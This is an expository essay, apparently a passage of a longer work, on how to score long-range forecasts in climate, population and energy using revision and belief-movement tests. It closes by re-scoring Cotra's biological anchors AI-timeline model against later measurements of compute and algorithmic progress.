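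Warrick and colleagues named the polar ice sheets as a major source of uncertainty, so readers knew which part of the projection to distrust. They also found that the choice of emissions scenario hardly affected sea level in the first half of this century, because past emissions had already determined much of the rise. The thirty-year score therefore mostly tests the science and needs little correction for emissions. But it doesn't measure how well the same methods would handle very high or very low emissions later on.

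#### Offsets with a common cause

Some errors offset each other for a reason, and those are more likely to keep doing so. Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, split the errors in country projections from 1973–1994 into four parts:

error in population = error in the starting count + error from births + error from deaths + error from migration

He expressed each part on a logarithmic scale so that the parts could be added. The typical projection was 13% off when he added the sizes of the four errors and ignored their signs, but 7% off when he let them cancel. About 40% of the error therefore did not show in the final population.

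Errors in births and deaths were the most likely to offset each other. In 41% of cases, forecasters projected too many of both, and in 20% they projected too few of both. One likely reason is that economic and social development tends to reduce both birth and death rates, so a forecaster who underestimates a country's development will overestimate both.

No similar mechanism links the errors in the 1996 sea-level projection. If the world warms faster than expected, seawater expands more and ice sheets lose more ice, so errors in projecting the two would tend to add up. A scorer who finds errors that offset each other should look for a common cause, and should not expect the offset to continue if there isn't one.

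#### The regional test

Errors are less likely to cancel when projections are compared with observations region by region. Camargo and colleagues did this for the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections, using satellite measurements from 2007 to 2022 (*A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, 2026). Earlier work had found close agreement in the global average up to 2018, but Wang, Church and colleagues warned that trends are hard to detect over such a short period (*Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, 2021).

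Natural variations such as El Niño move so much water that they can hide a regional sea-level trend for years. Camargo and colleagues tried three ways of filtering them out. With the best filter, the projections agreed with the observations within a 90% interval over 96% of the ocean area studied. Sea level had risen faster than projected in some regions and more slowly in others.

This is encouraging, but the test is partly circular. The researchers judged the filters by how closely the filtered observations matched the projections, and the best one roughly halved the regional differences. Choosing a filter that way tends to make any projection look better. They could have avoided this by choosing the filter on simulated data where the true trend was known.

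The global average doesn't have this problem, because it needs no filter. The projected rise was 4.0 mm a year and the measured rise was 3.7 mm. The components are less reassuring:

| Sea-level rise, 2007–2022 (mm a year) | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion and ocean circulation | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Water added from land | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Both projected components look too high, so offsetting errors can't explain why the total was nearly right. The measured components add up to only 2.5 mm, well short of the measured total, so some of the measurements must be wrong or incomplete. Until researchers resolve that gap, the score for the projected total is better supported than the score for either component.

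The agreement also holds only for recent years. According to Slangen and colleagues, a 2019 IPCC report found that models could explain 99% of the sea-level rise from 2006 to 2015, but only 51% of the rise from 1901 to 1990.

### Counting independent tests

Bulatao reports that ten of eleven world population forecasts published from 1957 onwards came within 4% of the population in 2000. All ten concern the same outcome, so they are not ten separate successes. If disease had cut the world's population sharply in the 1990s, most of the earlier forecasts would have failed together.

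The calculation that reduced results for 56 countries to about five independent ones also works for repeated projections of one total. Suppose there are *n* projections whose errors have the same variance, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then the variance of one error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For independent errors it would be multiplied by 1 ÷ n. The group is therefore worth:

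effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 12 projections are worth | 100 projections are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a dozen projections provide less evidence than two independent ones, and increasing the number to 100 barely helps. The effective number of independent projections can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation.

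One outcome is not enough to estimate the correlation for the UN's projections, but it was probably strong, because all the projections for 2000 that the National Research Council panel examined were too high. If ten independent projections were each equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would be too high about once in 1,000 times.

#### What successive editions share

Bulatao's results show where some of the correlation comes from. The 27 world projections he examined came from only seven sets of forecasts, each scored at several horizons. China, India and Nigeria were each among the largest sources of error in 24 of the 27, and the United States in 26. These four countries accounted for almost 40% of the absolute error.

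The causes of error also recurred. Forecasters repeatedly started with too high a population for Nigeria, which produced up to a fifth of the world's absolute error. They underestimated the population of the United States every time, partly because they expected too little immigration. A new edition that uses the same census and migration assumptions will repeat these errors, even if the rest of the work is careful.

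Climate projections share methods as well as data. Many of the projections from the 1970s took their estimate of the climate's sensitivity from a few early models, several of them built by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald. Three of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored came from a single model, the one Hansen's team used in 1988. For sea level, the IPCC's Working Group I used a simple climate model in 2001 based on one from 1996, and reached conclusions qualitatively similar to those of the 1996 report. If the 2001 projection also turns out well, that will partly be a repeat of the earlier success.

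Failures can be correlated too. The IEA projected roughly flat solar growth in 13 editions, which is closer to one repeated mistake than to 13 separate ones.

More projections of the same total add little evidence, so a scorer who wants stronger evidence should check projections of other outcomes, such as a population's age structure or the regional pattern of warming.

### Which projections get scored

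People are more likely to remember a projection if it was strikingly right or wrong. One famous example is a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich expected growing demand to push the prices up over ten years, but all five fell and Simon won. Green and colleagues cite the bet to argue that people are wrong to think the future will differ from the past. But metal prices tend to move together, so the bet was closer to one test than to five. It might also have attracted much less attention if the result had been mixed.

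A small amount of selection can change the apparent record a lot. Suppose forecasters publish 40 projections and 20 turn out accurate. Decades later, researchers can find 16 of the accurate ones but only 6 of the others, perhaps because institutions preferred to reprint their successes. The researchers will report that 16 of 22 projections, or 73%, were accurate, when the true figure was 50%. If critics had instead preserved the failures, the record would look worse than it was.

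Selection by format is harder to notice. Hausfather and colleagues could score only published numerical projections, which leaves out scientists who described future warming only in words or never published their calculations. Those scientists may have been less confident in their results, and there is no way to tell whether they were less accurate.

Hausfather and colleagues say that they treat model runs as projections when the modellers intended a realistic scenario and the actual forcing turned out to be qualitatively similar. A scorer can check the modellers' intention in the original paper, but can judge the similarity only afterwards. If the team had applied the second condition strictly, it would have removed projections with bad inputs, which could have made the projections look more accurate as a group. But it kept all three of Hansen's scenarios, including two that differed greatly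 from what happened, so the condition does not seem to have inflated the results.

Leaving the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis made little difference either. The projection had a skill score of 0.56 on temperature, and including it would have lowered the average from 0.69 to about 0.68. The paper gives the excluded projection's score, so readers can check this.

Evaluations of a single projection are the most vulnerable to selection bias. Green and colleagues tested only the IPCC's 1992 warming rate, which they chose because it was influential and old enough to allow a longer test. Both reasons are sensible, and neither depends on the projection's accuracy. The 1996 sea-level projection is a similar case. The IPCC's 1990 report had projected a larger rise, and scoring both projections would be better evidence of the IPCC's record than scoring either one.

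A fair evaluation needs rules that someone could apply without knowing what happened:

- Name the journals, agencies or archives to search, and the range of publication dates. For a regular series, include every edition.
- State what a projection must contain, such as a quantity, a date and a number, and report how many were rejected for lacking it.
- Decide from the original text which scenario the authors considered most likely. If they didn't choose one, score all the scenarios separately or none of them.
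- Keep projections that their authors later withdrew, and series that have been discontinued.
- Choose the benchmark, the error measure and the final year of data before calculating any scores.
- Have someone who hasn't seen the outcomes read the values off old graphs, where a small judgment about the position of a line can favour one result.

Researchers will still fail to find some projections, but they can calculate how much the missing ones could change the success rate. In the example above, they might know from old catalogues that 40 projections existed, even though they could score only 22, of which 73% were accurate. The success rate for all 40 would be between 40%, if every missing projection was inaccurate, and 85%, if every one was accurate. That range is unsatisfyingly wide, but it includes the true rate of 50%, which researchers would overestimate if they relied on the 73% alone.

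## Errors that recurred in all three fields

Climate researchers, demographers and energy analysts use different data and methods, but they have made some similar mistakes. This table compares five kinds of error across the three fields.

| Error | Climate | Population | Energy | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assumptions kept too long | Growth in CFCs assumed in 1983, published in 1988 | Falls in fertility expected to level off | Solar additions kept flat in 13 editions | California's planners dropped the old trend in electricity demand |
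| Turning points missed | Few to miss, as warming was fairly steady | Britain's baby boom and its end | The 1973 embargo and shale gas | Climate models of the 1970s projected warming when the world seemed to be cooling |
| Ranges too narrow | Few stated ranges to test | UN variants held about 20% of countries after ten years | EIA scenarios held 14% of outcomes | UN variants are too wide for the world total |
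| Human choices predicted worse than physical or biological processes | Seven of 17 projections failed on temperature, three after correcting for forcing | Larger errors in birth rates than in death rates | Large errors from laws, growth and efficiency | The IPCC's 1995 report had the right carbon dioxide and the wrong warming |
| Errors mostly in one direction | No systematic bias | Fertility too high in most regions | Solar too low | Early nuclear forecasts too high |

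The pattern in the last row is the weakest. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in climate models, and energy forecasters underestimated solar power but overestimated nuclear power. Even the nuclear error was not consistent, since the EIA reports that its projections of American nuclear generation since 2005 have been fairly close. Shifting every long-range forecast in the same direction would have made some more accurate and others less so.

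Large errors cluster around turning points partly by definition, because a forecaster who extends a trend does well until the trend changes. To show that forecasters are bad at turning points, a scorer would also have to count the ones they predicted that never came, since a forecaster who always expects a change will be right some of the time and wrong many other times. In 1865, for example, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England could either burn its coal quickly and run out or burn it slowly and decline. Craig and colleagues point out that oil and other new technologies proved him wrong.

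Shell did about as well as anyone could before 1973. Its planners wrote scenarios that showed the growing market power of a few oil producers, which helped its managers respond faster to the embargo. But the planners could not say when an embargo would come, or be sure that one would.

Forecasters usually can't estimate the chance that their model leaves out something important, which is one reason their ranges are too narrow. California's official forecasts of peak electricity demand were generally within 5% of the actual figure, and usually too high, yet the state had repeated power cuts in 2000–2001. The cuts followed a dry winter that reduced hydroelectric power, simultaneous shutdowns at many plants, and market rules that suppliers could exploit. A wider range for demand would not have accounted for any of these problems.

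### Why human choices are harder to predict

Craig and colleagues explain the difficulty with four conditions that Hodges and Dewar proposed. People can have high confidence in a model only if they can observe the system it describes and collect plenty of accurate data about it. The system's structure must also stay the same over time and when conditions outside the model change. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but long-range energy use fails the two about stable structure because people invent new technologies and change their habits.

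Global warming only partly meets the conditions. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2050 by the same physics as in 1980, but emissions depend on decisions nobody has made yet. By the same reasoning, ice sheets are an exception among physical systems. An ice sheet that starts to collapse may behave differently than it did when scientists observed it, so its past is a poor guide.

Errors about human behavior and errors about physical processes often differ only modestly in size. Wrong inputs caused only about half of the error in Hansen's Scenario B, and the error in projected birth rates was less than twice the error in projected death rates. Death rates also depend on human choices, such as smoking and hospital spending, so population records don't cleanly separate the two kinds of error.

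### Core assumptions and assumption drag

Long before most of these records existed, the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology (*Forecasting*, 1978). He compared forecasts of the same quantities across methods, institutions and horizons.

His main finding was that a forecast's core assumptions mattered more than its method. Core assumptions are the forecaster's basic beliefs about the setting, such as whether families will keep getting smaller or whether energy use will keep growing with the economy. Several methods will give a reasonable answer if these assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, a more sophisticated method will mostly work out the consequences of the mistake in more detail.

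Ascher used the term *assumption drag* for forecasters' continued reliance on core assumptions after the evidence has turned against them. This can happen even when forecasters are willing to revise their assumptions. When birth rates fall for three years, a demographer can't tell whether families want fewer children or are having them later. Large models also take years to build and run. Hansen's assumptions about CFCs, for example, were already five years old when his team published its projection.

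In an example from another field, *Predicting doctorate production in the U.S.A. Some lessons for long-range forecasters* compares nine major forecasts of how many doctorates American universities would award in the 1970s. Different groups produced the forecasts independently. One was quite accurate, but overall they were too high, mainly because the forecasters assumed that students would keep pursuing doctorates at close to existing rates, even though traditional demand for graduates was falling. Agreement among the nine was therefore weak evidence that they were right. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, makes the same point about environmental models, whose builders often share outlooks, methods and data.

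#### What later work adds

Bill Keepin's check of a large energy study supports Ascher's finding. The study, by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, had taken several years and millions of dollars. Keepin reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its key input assumptions, so the model itself had added very little. A study of American electricity companies' forecasts for 1972–1982 also found that statistical models of the economy were no more accurate than extending trends or using judgment.

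Other results show that the choice of method can affect accuracy. The same researcher found that combining several statistical techniques gave better forecasts than any one of them, presumably because some of their errors cancelled. Demographers' long-range projections for individual countries were more accurate than an assumption of constant growth, partly because the cohort method tracks how many people are reaching childbearing age. Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 energy forecast was far too high even though its price assumptions were about right.

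Assumptions are also hard to separate from methods. The IEA's forecast of flat solar additions could count as a belief about the market or as a feature of the model. If every serious mistake counts as an error in a core assumption, nothing could refute Ascher's claim. The claim is more useful as advice to check the main assumptions before adding detail to the model.

Ascher thought that short-range forecasting could improve but that long-range forecasting probably would not, because society changes in rapid and unexpected ways. The National Research Council panel's evidence on population fits this, since projections over the same number of years hardly became more accurate after the 1970s. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, suggest another obstacle, that forecasters rarely check their old work. But checking alone is not enough. The EIA regularly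 reviews its past projections and knows which way its rule of assuming unchanged laws tends to bias them, yet it keeps the rule for policy analysis.

### Testing forecasts by their revisions

A scorer can find evidence of assumption drag before the target year. Suppose a forecaster publishes a new figure for 2050 every year and has raised it every time. If they expect to raise it again next year, the current figure is too low by their own reasoning.

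The economist William Nordhaus developed this idea into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecast uses all the available information, only news can change it, and nobody can predict news. The next revision should therefore be unpredictable from the last one. One way to test this is a regression:

rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error

Here rₜ is the latest revision for a fixed target year and rₜ₋₁ is the one before. Both *a* and *b* should be zero. A positive *b* means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative *b* means they tend to reverse, as they would if the forecaster overreacted to news. If *a* is not zero, the forecasts drift up or down whatever the size of the last revision.

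Nordhaus found that successive revisions to many economic and energy forecasts tended to go in the same direction. He thought forecasters adjusted too slowly to surprises.

#### Anchoring

A forecaster who stays too close to the previous figure is *anchoring* on it. Suppose the figure for 2050 is 100 when new evidence arrives that supports 132. The forecaster doesn't quite trust the evidence and closes only half of the remaining gap each year:

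| Edition | Forecast for 2050 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 2 | 116 | +16 |
| 3 | 124 | +8 |
| 4 | 128 | +4 |
| 5 | 130 | +2 |
| 6 | 131 | +1 |

Each revision is half the one before, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5. More generally, a forecaster who closes a share *k* of the gap each year produces a *b* of 1 − *k*, provided that further news is unpredictable.

A reader can use the result to correct the forecast. If *a* is zero, the remaining revisions should add up to the last revision multiplied by *b* ÷ (1 − *b*). After the second edition, that is 16 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 16. Adding it to 116 gives 132, the figure the evidence supported all along. A reader could have worked this out decades before 2050, given an estimate of *b* from the forecaster's earlier work.

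The American energy forecasts after the oil embargo look like anchoring. In 1975 the official forecast for 2000 fell from 201 exajoules to 172, which closed only 30% of the gap to the actual figure of 103. But some of that gap came from events after 1975, including the second oil shock, so the forecasters had not necessarily ignored the evidence available to them.

#### Fixed modelling rules

A fixed rule can produce steady revisions without any anchoring. If a market keeps growing and an agency always assumes it will stay at its latest size, the agency's successive forecasts for 2050 might be 100, 104, 110, 115, 122, 128 and 136, each 4 to 8 higher than the one before.

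The regression gives a slope of about −0.04 and a constant of 6.6. The slope is close to zero because the size of one revision barely helps predict the size of the next. A scorer who looked only at the slope would pass these forecasts and miss the problem in the constant, which should also be close to zero. Five pairs of revisions are too few to estimate the constant well (its standard error is about 3.3), so it is simpler to check the average revision, which is 6 with a standard error of about 0.6.

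The IEA's solar projections followed this pattern. The EIA's rule that tax credits expire on schedule has a similar effect, because whenever Congress extends the credits, the EIA projects more wind and solar power in a later edition. Both agencies follow stated rules, so these revisions don't necessarily mean that they update badly. But because the revisions are predictable, the projections should not be read as forecasts, and readers can tell which way to adjust them.

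Solar projections kept rising and nuclear forecasts kept falling. Readers who expected the next revision to go the same way as the last few could have adjusted both in the right direction long before the target years, though they would not have known how far to adjust them.

#### What the test can miss

Checking whether successive revisions run in one direction can detect slow use of new information, but it does little to reveal a mistake that no new information has exposed. A forecaster who never changes a figure passes this test, however wrong the figure is. The UN's projections of the population in 2000 moved down, up and down again between the 1958, 1963, 1968 and 1980 editions, so the revisions did not run in one direction, but all four projections were too high.

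An unbiased forecaster can also revise upward several times in a row. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a setback that would lower the forecast by 9, and raises the forecast by 1 in every year without one. The expected revision is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), but there is a 53% chance of six increases in a row. Scorers therefore need a long series of revisions or several forecasters to detect bias, especially when the forecast allows for a rare disaster.

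Some revisions have nothing to do with the forecaster's judgment. If an agency changes how it counts solar capacity, every figure may rise at once. The scorer needs to convert the old editions to the new definition before comparing them with later ones.

### Testing a series of probabilities

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) develops a related test for forecasters who repeatedly update the probability of an event. The test compares how much the probability moved with how much uncertainty disappeared. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

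For someone who updates correctly, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. Suppose the probability changes from p to q. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the squared change leaves:

(2p − 1) × (p − q)

If p was the right probability given the evidence, the average of the values q might take is also p. The second bracket therefore averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

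Three invented forecasters all begin at 50% and end at 90%:

| Probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50%, 80%, 50%, 80%, 90% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The second forecaster became much more certain with very little movement, which suggests slow updating. The third moved a lot for the same gain in certainty, which suggests overreaction to news that didn't last. One series is weak evidence of either, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes receive evidence that points one way and then the other. The scorer needs to average the difference between movement and gain in certainty over many questions.

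As with Nordhaus's test, the scorer doesn't have to wait for the outcome, which may be decades away. The scorer can use the latest probability as the end point.

The test can be misleading when a forecaster drifts towards 50%. Someone who goes from 10% to 50% in steps of 10 points has a movement of 0.04, while uncertainty *rises* by 0.16. That looks like too much movement, although this forecaster updates as gradually as the second one. Checking whether the changes tend to have the same sign helps to tell slow drift from overreaction.

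### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can prompt people to prevent what it describes. Craig and colleagues note that a wrong projection would then be a sign that the model had succeeded. In his 2005 paper, Ascher complains that many models of environmental problems leave out the policies that governments are likely to adopt in response. His example is a projection of warming that assumes no Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. If governments carry out the treaty, he argues, the gap between the projection and the outcome isn't a forecast error in the usual sense.

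The Montreal Protocol is the clearest example. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later agreed to phase it out. The ozone loss projected if CFC use kept growing did not happen, largely because governments acted on the warning.

The Montreal Protocol made Hansen's 1988 warming projection less accurate, because Scenario B assumed that the gases restricted by the treaty would keep growing. The projection did not prompt the treaty, which governments had signed before his paper came out, mainly to protect the ozone layer. A scorer should therefore adjust the forcing in Scenario B for the treaty's effect, but should not credit the forecast with bringing the treaty about.

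Forecasters can easily excuse a bad forecast by saying that people listened to the warning. This explanation is credible only if the original forecast stated what would happen without action and records show that the forecast influenced the people who acted. The model should also give roughly the right answer once the scorer adds the policies those people adopted. For example, chemists can check whether ozone responded as expected to the CFCs actually released, much as climate researchers calculate a conditional score.

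A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. In the 1970s California's planners correctly expected electricity demand to grow more slowly, but their analysis also shaped state and later federal efficiency laws, which reduced demand and led power companies to cancel plants. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it first seems. But publishing an optimistic figure isn't enough to make it happen. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end American oil imports by 1980, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

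When people react to a forecast, the most accurate number may not be the most useful one. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and that the chance that they act equals the risk the forecaster publishes:

| Published risk | Chance that governments act | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 73% |
| 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 80% | 80% | 24% |

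Only a published risk of 47% matches the actual risk, so it would score best over many such cases. But publishing 80% would make the world much safer. The forecaster can avoid this conflict by publishing two conditional forecasts, 80% without action and 10% with it. Both remain correct whatever governments decide, although a scorer can test only the one whose condition came true.

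## Scoring AI forecasts before they come due

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that gave a 46% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be within reach by 2050. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Cotra's forecast will score 0.29 if the computing power is within reach by 2050 and 0.21 if it isn't. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25 either way. These scores are so close that, even in 2050, the forecast's result will provide very little evidence about her method.

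An AI forecast's underlying numbers are more useful for early scoring than its final prediction, because many of them describe the 2020s. Researchers have already published early tests of such forecasts, in which they reran old models with newer inputs or graded how closely events were keeping pace with the forecasts. Conditional scores, tests of ranges and revision tests come from older fields, and the case for using them on AI forecasts is inferred from those fields' records.

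### How Cotra's report reached a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For systems that resemble today's neural networks, the formula is:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per second, and P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience it needs for training. H, the *effective horizon*, is the length of each piece in seconds, roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

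Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, P at about 3 × 10¹⁴ and α at about 0.8. A reader's comment on her later update gives the report's median requirement as 22 trillion pieces of data. If each piece lasts 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. If each lasts a year, training takes about a million times as many. Cotra called this length, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates for brain-like networks run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

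She then combined these estimates with others based on biology, which gave the report its name:

| Hypothesis about the computation required | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain performs in a lifetime, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of hours or days | 30% |
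| Brain-like network, horizon of months or years | 15% |
| What all animal brains performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The evolution figure is 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history multiplied by 10²⁵ operations per second, assuming the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. In the model, nobody builds transformative AI this century if the last hypothesis is true.

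The second half of the model estimates when someone could afford this much computation from forecasts of how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast spending on the largest training run grows, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation required. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs, which produced medians of 2090 and 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

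### The inputs beside later measurements

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He used a comparison by John Crox, who had set the report's growth rates and those of a successor model beside estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI. The expected growth in computing power in this table comes from dividing the other two expected figures:

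| Growth per year | Expected | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 2.8× | 3.6× | 23% too low |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 57% too low |
| Effective computing power (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× | 66% too low |

Both errors go in the same direction, so they compound. After five years, effective computing power would be about 230 times the model's projection. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but she left out a third factor, longer training runs.

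Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her model's other three main components. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. Cotra reduced this to roughly 30%, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet.

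That adjustment caused about a third of the error in the algorithm forecast. The rest came from the source, whose figure of 72% was already far below the measured 200%. Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold depending on how difficult the task is, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

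The measurements are estimates, like the observed forcing in the climate scores. Epoch estimated in December 2022 that algorithmic progress halved the required computation every 0.75 years, a gain of 2.5 times a year rather than 3.0. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also uses Epoch's data, puts growth in effective computing power at about 12 times a year and the growth originally projected with the successor model at about 2.5 times. The size of the error differs between sources, but its direction is the same.

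The base data were also wrong. Cotra's figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. She had used an older chip and its public rental price, although large companies pay less, and assumed that companies would use a third of a chip's capacity, when they later managed about half. At the model's own growth rate, this error shifts the forecast date by less than two years. Errors in growth rates mattered much more, as they did in long-range population projections.

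### What the model gives with corrected inputs

A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If growth is constant, the time needed to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
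| As expected | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

The first row leads to about 2042 and the last row to about 2032. Correcting the algorithms alone removes more than eight of those ten years. The real model's date was 2052, later than the first row's, because it assumed that spending would grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

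Crox got a similar result for the successor model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's numbers, the model's median is 2030.

These corrected dates assume that the growth of the early 2020s will continue. Spending can't triple every year for long because it would outgrow the economy, so the corrected model describes the past five years better than the next fifteen. Simply extending the measured rate risks repeating the mistake of the 1970s nuclear forecasts.

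#### When the correction makes things worse

Replacing a forecaster's inputs with other people's forecasts is less reliable than replacing them with measurements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model:

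| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

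The median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters were closer on algorithms, but their forecast of slow growth in spending outweighed this. By 2023 the largest training run had cost more than they expected for 2024, though still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025. Computation per dollar had already passed both forecasts.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the tournament's forecasters, who were asked about retail chip prices rather than what a large company would pay, and about image recognition rather than how fast general AI would improve. Cotra's figure for computation per dollar was closer to the later estimate, but she had revised it in 2022, the year of the tournament, so it was no older than theirs. In 2023 it was too early to tell whose figure for the largest training run would be more accurate.

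The superforecasters' overall forecast differed even more from the model's. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. Most of that disagreement must be about the model's structure or the computing requirement, neither of which the input questions covered.

### The computing requirement is still untested

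Nobody can yet give Cotra's model a conditional score like those for climate models, because no transformative AI system exists whose compute requirement could be compared with the model's estimate. Putting better inputs into the model only produces a new forecast. Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion rests largely on the same fast growth, so the match adds little evidence for the model.

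In the report, Cotra gave no weight to requirements below 10²³ operations, the amount used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the weight on those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative system already. A scorer can partly test the forecast by repeating this step as computing power grows.

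Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If effective computing power has grown 10.7-fold each year since, the largest runs of late 2026 are worth about 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms. The same calculation gives approximate dates for passing each requirement:

| Requirement | At the expected growth | At the measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ (human lifetime, adjusted) | 2026 | 2023 |
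| 10³¹ (brain-like network, short horizon) | 2034 | 2027 |
| 10³⁸ (brain-like network, long horizon) | 2046 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

AI companies have passed the first requirement without producing a transformative system, which counts against the lifetime hypothesis. If growth continued and nothing transformative had appeared by about 2040, most of Cotra's distribution would look wrong. This test of the requirement could start giving results long before 2050.

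The dates are rough. They are based on applying the measured progress of leading AI systems to every hypothesis, while Cotra expected less room for improvement under hypotheses that already required little computation. A company also needs time to build a system after it can afford the computation. Removing the hypotheses that require the least computation pushes the forecast later, so a rerun that corrects only the growth rates will give a date that is somewhat too early.

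#### Horizons, data and new methods

Alexander thinks the choice of horizon matters little, because the high and low estimates roughly offset each other and leave an average near the middle one. That is reasonable for a forecast centred on the 2050s. But the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations amounts to nearly seven years even at the measured growth rate, which is a lot for a forecast centred on 2030.

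The report assumed that the data needed would grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, but a 2022 study of language models, known as Chinchilla, found a power of 1. A network 1,000 times larger would then need 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), readers disagreed about the implications. If a transformative system must be as large as a brain, it needs four times the computation, which delays it by about seven months at the measured growth rate, but the computation needed may fall if a smaller network with more data is enough.

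One reader cited an estimate by the blogger Nostalgebraist that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text were available, far less than the report's 22 trillion pieces of data. Other kinds of data may fill the gap, but the model has no term for a data shortage.

Some objections concern the whole approach. In *Biological anchors external review*, Lin doubts that the network designs of 2022 would scale to general intelligence at all. She also questions whether the evolution estimate is an upper limit, because nobody knows how to define a set of designs that includes a suitable one and that researchers could search efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that this hasn't happened so far, but credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than the report's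 forecast.

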